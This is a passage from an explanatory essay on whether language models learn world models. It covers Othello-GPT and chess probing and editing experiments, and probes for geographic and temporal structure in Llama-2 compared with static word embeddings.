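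where φ takes the house straight to its temperature and *g* is a simple function such as a linear probe. Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets the temperature from the text itself. This is harder to meet than it sounds, since counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of geography. The model is *emergent* if no simple function gets the temperature from the output, which rules out a probe that reads 18 just before the network writes "eighteen". It is *causal* if it has a predictable effect on some aspect of the output.

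This definition concerns how a network works rather than how well it predicts, so a lookup table that gave every next position in tic-tac-toe would have no model of the game. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work and compare their definition to what Andreas called a map in a 2024 essay. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, also shows where the planets will be later, but it can't show what would happen if one of them disappeared, as a simulator can. For the house, a map would give the two temperatures, and an orrery would give their course over a day in which the diarist behaves as usual. A simulator would give 19 degrees with the heating on and 17 with it off, which is what Sutton asks of a transition model.

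Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even tracking states and the rules by which they change falls short of understanding. Their example, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. Someone who tracked every domino could say which ones would fall, but not that a certain domino stays up because 641 is prime. Sutton's charge is about prediction, though, so tracking the dominoes would presumably be enough to answer it.

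### What activations can add to the text

All these standards assume that activations are able to tell us something about the world. A simple argument seems to show that they can add nothing. A network computes its activations from the input and the weights by fixed arithmetic, so anyone who has both can work out the activations exactly and learns nothing more by looking at them. In the notation of information theory,

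*I*(world ; activations | input, weights) = 0

The *mutual information* *I* measures how much we learn about one thing from another, and the bar means "given". In the town where the witnesses look outside, if a probe finds 0.94 after two reports of rain, we learn nothing about the weather that we couldn't work out from the reports and the witnesses' reliability.

Pimentel and colleagues prove a version of this for single sentences. Processing data can't add information about its source, so the activations can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which they think is a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much.

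The same reasoning applies to the weights. Pretraining computes them from the corpus, with some randomness that has nothing to do with the world. So if a probe finds a city's latitude in the activations for the city's name, the latitude comes from what people wrote or from something that follows from it. On this argument, a probe of a pretrained model can only show how the network has organized text.

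It applies most clearly to a *text-implied state*, a world state that the words of the input and the rules of the domain determine. For example, the list of moves in a game determines the position on the board, and two diary entries could determine the temperature of a room.

But a network can do something useful and difficult without adding information. The number 8633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so a network whose activations for 8633 let a linear probe read off both factors would add no information, but it would make the factors much easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this as *ease of extraction* and call for a more rigorous definition of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one measure, roughly the number of bits needed to send someone the labels if they already have the activations. This measure favors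 probes that are both accurate and simple.

Well-organized text can also be more accurate than the person who wrote part of it. Suppose a diary records 18 degrees inside, 8 outside and the heating on, and an hour later the diarist misreads the thermometer and writes 16. A network that had learned from thousands of other diaries how rooms warm up could represent the temperature as 19 in its activations and treat the 16 as a mistake. The 19 would be correct and would come entirely from text, even though the diarist wrote 16. But if every thermometer in the corpus read three degrees low, and there were no other clue, no network could detect the error from the diaries.

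### The comparison with a brain

A defender of language models can also reply that the same is true of a brain and its senses. Li and colleagues cite the discovery of place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular place, as an early example of a world model in their sense. Apart from noise, the firing of these cells depends only on signals from the rat's senses and the prior state of its brain, so anyone with complete records of both could work out the firing and would learn nothing more about the room from it. Yet nobody concludes from this that the rat has merely organized its sensations.

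This reply seems to defeat the information argument, which would otherwise show that no animal represents the world either. But the light that reaches a rat from a wall isn't shaped by anyone's opinions, whereas most text is, though a rain gauge's log comes close to being an exception. The rat can also turn its head, and what it senses next depends on both that movement and what is there, so it can discover that the wall isn't where it expected. The feedback claim is about this second difference, which the reply doesn't address.

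Herrmann and Levinstein make a related comparison in reply to the view that a system trained to predict words can't have beliefs. They argue that a system's goal doesn't settle how it reaches that goal. Humans are partly the product of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains. This is a good objection to inferring from the loss alone that a network models only speakers. Sutton could answer that natural selection itself tests organisms against the world. A rat with a bad map of its surroundings may starve, whereas a network with a bad map gets a higher loss only if the error affects its predictions of text.

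### A ladder of tests

Together, these standards and arguments suggest six tests, in rough order of difficulty. The table applies them to the diary model.

| Test | What a researcher would have to find |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A linear probe reads the room's temperature from the activations on new diaries, and does much worse on a control task. |
| Beyond word associations | The probe does better than one fitted to static word embeddings. |
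| Used | Changing the temperature in the activations from 18 to 24 makes the model less likely to write "turned the heating on". |
| Stable when the situation changes | The same probe and the same edit still work for a different house, season or style of diary. |
| Tracks the world where speakers are wrong | The probe reads 19 when the room is at 19 and the diarist has written 16. |
| Predicts the effects of actions | The model expects 19 degrees with the heating on and 17 with it off, even if no diarist ever left it off at 18. |

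A network that modelled only the diarists could pass every test up to and including stability. A diarist's belief about the temperature may be easy to decode, goes beyond word associations, and affects whether the diarist turns on the heating in any house. To tell whether the network represents the belief or the actual temperature, a researcher needs cases where the two differ, labelled using a better thermometer, not the diary.

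The order of the six tests isn't strict, because a network might predict the effects of actions well by some means that no probe has found, and researchers can test its predictions without examining its internals. The tests also leave out the feedback and goal claims. A diary model could pass all six, and both claims could still apply to it.

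## What do the board-game experiments show?

Othello-GPT is still the best-known case for world models inside language models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Board games suit this kind of experiment because a short program can compute the exact position after every move, so a researcher always has correct labels for a probe. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) made this argument for chess, and used simple prompts to test which parts of the position a language model had tracked. It stopped short of looking for the position in the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took that step with the simpler game of Othello. (Li later co-wrote the definition of a world model that keeps the world and the data apart.)

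### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens with E3, the white disc on E4 is trapped between the black discs on E3 and E5 and turns black. White now has a single disc, on D5, and can play D3, F3 or F5.

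Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. Nothing in the tokens indicates that C4 is next to B4, and the networks never received the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one transformer on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games between human players and kept the rest for testing. They trained another on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

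On games outside its training data, the network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check whether the network had simply memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of the possible games from training, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

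### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on random weights. On the network trained on human games, nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% at best.

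Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this result did not impress her, because a powerful nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. The comparison with random weights only partly answers her, since a trained network might, without computing the board, store the moves in a form that makes it easier for the probe to do so.

Editing the activations is a better test of whether the network uses the board that the probe reads. Suppose Black has opened with E3, and a researcher changes the activations until the probe reads E4 as white again. On that board, F3 is no longer legal for White because it would trap nothing. C4, E2 and E6 become legal, and D3 and F5 stay legal. If the network bases its predictions on this board, it should drop F3 and add C4, E2 and E6.

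Li and colleagues made such edits by changing the activations at the latest move so that the probe's output would be the new colour. They repeated the change at successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original position. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 edits to positions that a legal game could reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the changes to its activations. Over 1,000 edits to positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

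The E4 example is one of the unreachable boards, because Black's first move always traps a disc. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that the activations hold only a list of moves, since no list of legal moves leads to the edited board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the state of your ongoing game. Anyone who found one would conclude that whoever was calling out the moves was keeping track of the board.

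### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of by whether it was black or white.

| Method | Labels | Squares read correctly at the best layer |
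|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest state for that square at that move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. No weighted sum can compute this, just as none can compute the third bit in the process where that bit depends on whether the first two differ. So even if the activations record whose turn it is and which player's disc is on each square, relative to the player to move, a linear probe can't get the colour from them. It can still identify the empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that guessed the colour of the rest would score roughly 75%, which is what the linear probe scored.

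Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. It also means a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something, because the researcher may have defined the feature differently from how the network encodes it.

Labelling discs as "mine" or "theirs" made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from theirs to mine by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect edits with linear probes. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped, and editing this information changed the predictions too, though less cleanly.

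The linear result made Mitchell reconsider. She and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. A smaller replication, *othello gpt 0* (2025), describes a network that predicts legal moves on a 6×6 board 99.97% of the time. Linear probes again recover the position.

The most ambitious replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), is good evidence that many kinds of model can learn to predict legal moves, but it adds little to the evidence that they represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. In the abstract, Yuan and Søgaard claim up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. But the detailed results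 don't include a test of whether the models' activations give the state of each square. They show how closely one model's activations match another's after a linear mapping, with similarities between 69% and 97%. Two models could match closely because both store the list of moves in much the same way. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many synthetic games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time.

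### One procedure or many local rules?

An accurate probe doesn't show how the network computes the board position. A person would keep a picture of the board and update it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this, because each update would need a separate layer and a game lasts up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to get from the list of moves to the current position in a few steps.

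In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created examined those steps. According to Mitchell, they concluded that the network relies on many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The rule is wrong if the move trapped discs only along other lines. But many such rules, some of them contradicting each other, together give the right answer almost every time.

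In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree that asks up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons, with an R² above 0.7. They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the method worked less well.

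This tenfold difference comes from a rather extreme measure. On average, probability fell only about twice as much for the targeted pattern, and the network still predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must also contribute. They cite Maar's work on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this kind.

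Other evidence suggests that the network takes shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often settles on the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board becomes readable. When few squares are left, most of them are legal, so the whole position matters less. Yet edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions in this phase, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top prediction. The total rose as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58. They also found that linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, though they haven't tested whether the network uses this information.

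Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well with a complicated set of corrections. She contrasts this with an abstract model that could be adapted to something new, such as a 10×10 board. A commenter on the students' post, *othellogpt learned a bag of heuristics*, defends the network, arguing that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

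There is also evidence that the finished representation of the board is more abstract than the rules that produce it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules in which the tokens for the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98. Rotation raises the similarity of random directions only to 0.68. In networks trained on Othello and a variant with different rules, editing the variant's board with the Othello probe worked nearly as well as editing it with the variant's own probe.

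This dispute matters less for the charge than it might seem, because the local rules are about discs and squares, not about which tokens tend to follow which. A neuron that activates when one square is empty, the next holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond holds the player's own detects one kind of legal move in Othello. A network that represents the position clumsily still represents it. Clumsiness is a bigger worry for unfamiliar inputs, such as chess games designed to confuse a model.

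### A game with no speaker

Li and colleagues asked whether a network could predict moves so well from "surface statistics" alone, meaning a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the sequences. For Othello, the answer is clearly no. But the process behind the synthetic games is a program that draws legal moves at random. The charge that language models have no ground truth contrasts what people say with what happens, and nobody says anything in these games. So the experiment can't show which of the two a network would represent if they differed.

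The moves and fixed rules of a board game determine the board uniquely at each step, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, so the state implied by the text can't differ from the actual one. Nothing in the game corresponds to a diarist who writes that a room is 16 degrees when it is 19, so researchers can't use the game to check whether the network tracks the world when speakers are wrong. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) similarly notes that the field's clearest evidence comes from domains where the hidden state is objectively defined and "recoverable from strings".

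Chawla and colleagues loosened this condition. In one of their variants, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it traps, so the same opening can lead to two different boards depending on which game is being played. Suppose an opening is equally likely under both sets of rules, and leaves four legal moves in Othello and five in the variant. The best forecast gives a move that is legal in both games a probability of

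0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.225

The best possible forecast gives a probability of 0.125 to a move that is legal only in Othello and 0.1 to one that is legal only in the variant. A network trained on both games came very close to forecasting this well. Chawla and colleagues also found a part of the network that represents which game is being played. By editing it, they could change which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

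So a network can handle a state that the text so far leaves open. But in this case later moves depend on that state, so tracking it helps the network predict them. Tracking the weather behind the rumour gives no such help, and the target claim is about hidden states like the weather.

### Chess and the people who play it

Games between people have something like speakers, because a player chooses each move for a reason. Li and colleagues saw a sign of this when they edited one disc at a time to see which discs affected a prediction. In the network trained on synthetic games, almost all the influence came from the discs that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other discs also mattered, which makes sense if expert moves depend on the whole position.

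That network represented the board less accurately, and Nanda and colleagues' methods also worked poorly on it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that it had seen too few games. He trained two small transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as that network had seen. The transformers received only the written record of each game, one character at a time. In the larger one, linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when the network's weights were random. Classifying squares was harder than in Othello, because each chess square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece.

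Karvonen then picked a piece the network was about to move and removed it from the activations. The network's moves were legal on the board without that piece 92.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations unchanged. The edit also blurred the positions of other pawns.

Karvonen also tested whether the network represents the players' skill, as measured by Elo rating, which estimates strength from game results. A linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. He derived a direction for skill from the activations, for example by subtracting their average over 2,000 games between weak players from their average over 2,000 games between strong ones. He added it to the larger network's activations and had the network play against Stockfish, a strong chess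 program, at its weakest setting. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. When each game began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts the moves that weak players would make next. If he is right, the network could have played much better than it did, and it played badly because it was predicting people. This illustrates Sutton's point well. A system with the goal of winning would play as well as it could from any position, however skilled the earlier players seemed. The network's apparent goal comes from the people in its training data, who wanted to win.

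The same experiment counts against a simple version of the target claim, though, because the network learned about both the players and the position. It needed both, since a player's next move depends on where the pieces are. But a player's opinions affect only the choice of move. Even if a player misjudges a position, the record of the game determines where every piece stands. Karvonen's networks therefore learned from data that reflected human choices but contained no false reports.

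### What the training objective can find

A defender of language models could accept all of this and reply that the synthetic games were useful because they left people out. They show what next-token prediction can find when the text fully determines the state. The Othello network was trained only to predict the next move, yet it learned to compute the whole board and use it. So Sutton can't infer what a network learns simply from what the loss scores. The defender can add that plenty of ordinary text has the same property. For example, a program and its input usually determine its output, and the earlier lines of a worked calculation determine the next one.

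This reply seems right, but the synthetic games were unusually favourable in other ways. The data were plentiful for such a small world. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 49% of the time after training on 2,000 synthetic games and 10% after 2 million, and fell below 0.1% only with the full set of over 20 million. The network also had no easier way to reach a low loss. When every legal move is equally likely, it can't do well by learning players' habits, as a network trained on published chemistry could by learning that chemists seldom report low yields.

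Random play also helps a network learn the effects of actions, because the training data shows what follows from both sensible and senseless moves. Expert Othello players avoid most bad moves, so their games have the same kind of gap as the diaries in which the heating always goes on at 18 degrees. This may partly explain why the network trained on championship games is fragile. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this network produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

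## Do language models hold a map and a timeline, or only word associations?

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but a network can't derive Lyon's location from its name and has to learn it during training, mostly from text people wrote. Place names and dates therefore test whether the common reply, that models have internal world representations, holds for ordinary language.

### Reading coordinates from names

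The best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), tested whether language models learn a mass of superficial statistics or representations that reflect the real world. Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. One had 39,585 places around the world, such as the Caspian Sea, another had about 30,000 places in the United States, and a third had about 20,000 in New York City. The other three paired historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and newspaper headlines with their publication dates.

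They ran each name through the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe by *ridge regression*, which chooses the probe's weights *W* to minimize

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, and the same row of *Y* holds its true latitude and longitude, or its date. The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorize its training names.

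On new names, the probe for world places had an R² of 0.88 with the smallest model (7 billion weights) and 0.91 with the largest (70 billion). The figures were 0.79 and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.22 and 0.36 for places in New York City, probably because most of those places are obscure. Nonlinear probes did barely better, and asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference.

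Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a linear probe could produce a decent map even if the activations contained only a separate marker for each country, by assigning each marker the coordinates of the middle of its country. The geography would then be in the probe and not in the network. So they also trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. With the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a country was left out of training. The probe tended to put the country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence,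 since markers for larger regions and longer periods could produce the same pattern.

### Does the model use the map?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. In the smallest model, the activation of one such neuron had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron's activation to a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for all three works they tried, which is good evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict dates.

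The evidence for places is less specific. Setting one neuron to zero sharply raised the loss on some Wikipedia sentences. In a sentence that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. But a model that had only a marker for each continent would also use that marker to predict "Europe".

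Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran a more direct test on two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They edited the activations for a city's name so that a probe's reading moved closer to the city's true coordinates. A classifier reading the model's last layer then identified the city's country more accurately, and it did worse when they moved the probe's reading further away. Next-word predictions changed in the same way. This shows that something in the edited activations affects the model's later processing, but the classifier had to name the country, so a marker for each country could again explain the result.

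Similar doubts apply to dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a small part of the activations in OLMo2-7B that determines which verb tense the model uses for a given current year. Swapping that part between prompts could change the tense. In early layers, the swap worked more than 90% of the time even when the replacement came from a four-digit number unrelated to time. So that part may encode the kind of number the model has read rather than a point on a timeline.

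### The same probes without a language model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probes for world places and years of death using static word embeddings instead of Llama-2's activations. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, so no network processes the name. Barenholtz averaged the lists for names with several words. He kept the same names, division into training and test sets, and kind of probe.

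With three standard sets of embeddings, the R² for coordinates was 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model. For years of death, it was between 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.79. To find out how embeddings could predict location, Barenholtz looked for the words whose embeddings were most similar to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones were closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Together, such associations provide a good deal of information about longitude, even though none of the words refers to it.

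The language model still did much better. To work out what its lead consists of, we need the definition of R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose four cities are at latitudes 59, 58, 45 and 42. Their average is 51, and the squared distances from it are 64, 49, 36 and 81, which total 230. Now suppose a predictor is given only each city's country and always predicts that country's average latitude.

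| | True latitude | Guess the country's average | Right order, wrong places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 59 | 58.5 | 50 |
| Gothenburg | 58 | 58.5 | 49 |
| Milan | 45 | 43.5 | 53 |
| Rome | 42 | 43.5 | 50 |
| R² | | 0.98 | −0.26 |
| Correlation within countries | | 0 | 1 |

The squared errors of the country guesses add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 5/230, or 0.98, even though Stockholm and Gothenburg get the same guess. The *within-country correlation* measures how well the predictions match the differences between cities in the same country. To compute it, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true values and the predictions, then correlated what remained. The country guesses leave only zeros, so they score 0. The predictions in the last column get the order and spacing of cities within each country exactly right but put Italy north of Sweden. Their squared errors add up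 to 290, so their R² is negative, which is worse than guessing 51 for every city.

### Most of the lead is in the country and the century

On the real data, guessing the country's average gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama probe's predictions with its average prediction for that place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because the probe's placement of towns within countries was so noisy that removing it helped. The within-country correlations for latitude were 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static embeddings. For historical figures, guessing the average year for their century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, and none of these representations had a within-century correlation above 0.12.

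The language models' lead comes mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Barenholtz argues that richer word associations would produce this result, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

Part of the lead might also come from working out which place a name refers to. An average of word embeddings can't distinguish two towns that share a name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one static list of numbers, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. He compared all the representations on the places and people that have such a list.

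| | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death | Median error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one list per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
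| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the static lists for articles match Pythia on places and nearly match Llama on years of death, but their typical error for a place is twice Pythia's and three times Llama's. R² squares the errors, so a few very large ones can lower it a lot. Pythia probably places most towns fairly well and some very badly, which would explain why its R² is no higher. Barenholtz also acknowledges that the comparison favours the static lists in two ways. Each list is already tied to a particular place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and the lists come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

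Some of Barenholtz's other results favor the language models. Averaging Llama's input embeddings over all the tokens in a name gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of the improvement comes from how the network processes the name. Barenholtz also removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. A probe for the whole world gains most by separating countries, so its score understates how much the activations contain about positions within countries. When he also removed what the static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

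Barenholtz didn't rerun Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places in the United States, where R² was between 0.80 and 0.86. Those places are all in one country, so country markers can't explain the scores, though state markers might. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, which is small and more than three years old. He says he is claiming only that accurate decoding alone can't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such models. His comparison excludes causal evidence, such as the edits to Othello-GPT.

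### Leaving out a continent

A map should help a probe locate places far from those it was trained on. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and no representation predicted the missing coordinates better than a constant guess. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the static lists for Wikipedia articles scored −0.03 and −0.68. When the Americas were held out, the Llama probe's median longitude error was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

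The language models had a small but real advantage over the word associations Barenholtz tested when predicting time. When he held out each of five periods of history, R² was 0.19 for Llama, 0.11 for Pythia, and below zero for all the static embeddings.

Barenholtz takes the failure across continents as a sign that accurate decoding doesn't mean a model has a map, but work on how geography gets into word embeddings suggests another explanation.

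### How word counts produce circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the number that word embeddings try to capture. For any two words *i* and *j*, it is approximately

log( *P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) )

*P*ᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would if they were unrelated. The score is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict and negative when they do so less often. The embedding algorithm chooses a list of numbers for each word so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding up the products roughly gives that pair's score.

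Suppose the name of each season in a corpus has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce these scores if winter is (1, 0), spring is (0, 1), summer is (−1, 0) and autumn is (0, −1). The score for winter and summer, for example, is 1 × −1 + 0 × 0 = −1. When plotted, the four points lie on a circle in the right order, although nothing in the procedure specified that the seasons form a cycle.

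Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the score for two words depends only on the distance between them in time or space, a property they call *translation symmetry*, the embeddings vary in waves along the calendar, the timeline or the map. They found that the scores for months and years in English Wikipedia come close to having this property. The embeddings of the months form a circle, and those of the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that the scores fall with the distance between the states' centres. The main patterns this assumption predicts resemble those in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

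Next they removed the direct evidence by replacing the counts for every pair of months with what chance would predict, and the circle remained. People write "ski" more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse for "beach", so other words, even just ten strongly seasonal ones, contain enough information to put the months in order.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year *t*. The probability that someone writes word *i* is

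*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *t*ᵢ is the time of year when the word is most common, and *g* is largest at zero and falls as *t* moves away from it. Averaged over the year, how often two words occur together then depends only on the gap between their peaks, which is the symmetry the proof needs. This resembles the town in which reports of rain depend on the weather, except that a very simple statistic, the count of word pairs, is enough to recover the structure of the hidden cause.

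The theory also explains why a linear probe can read off a date or a latitude, and perhaps why it fails on a continent left out of its training data. The probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line, and more waves improve the approximation. The sum can follow the line closely within the range of the training data but take any value outside it. If Llama-2 represents places in a similar way, a probe trained without the Americas would fail there even if the model's activations reflected the layout of the whole world. The probe would also fail if the activations only marked which country a place is in, so leaving out a continent can't distinguish a map from a list of countries.

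The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context. The static embedding of "May" is out of place among the months because the word is also a verb, but Gemma moves it into the circle when the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

### Ordering speeches and cities without a probe

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found similar structure with an even simpler method. They used commercial models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. To define a direction for time, they took a few pairs of early and late texts, subtracted one text's list from the other's in each pair, and added up the differences. They then ranked all the texts by how far along that direction they lay.

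With three pairs, one model put the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in an order that had a Kendall's τ of 0.79 with the true one, which means about 90% of all pairs of addresses were in the right order. For the names of famous places, two pairs gave a correlation of 0.94 with longitude and 0.80 with latitude. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

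Feuerstein and colleagues applied the method to daily news articles from 2020 to 2025. It ordered the days between the early and late examples well but failed for dates outside them. They conclude that the direction reflects how news topics drift over a period rather than an abstract axis of time, and they also name jargon and changes in grammar as possible explanations. The ordering held when they masked years, events and people's names, though they describe these results as preliminary.

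### Do associations explain the map away?

Barenholtz treats static embeddings as an example of what Gurnee and Tegmark call superficial statistics. On this reading, a probe can find latitude in Llama-2 because the names of neighbouring towns appear near similar words, and there is no reason to think the network has a map.

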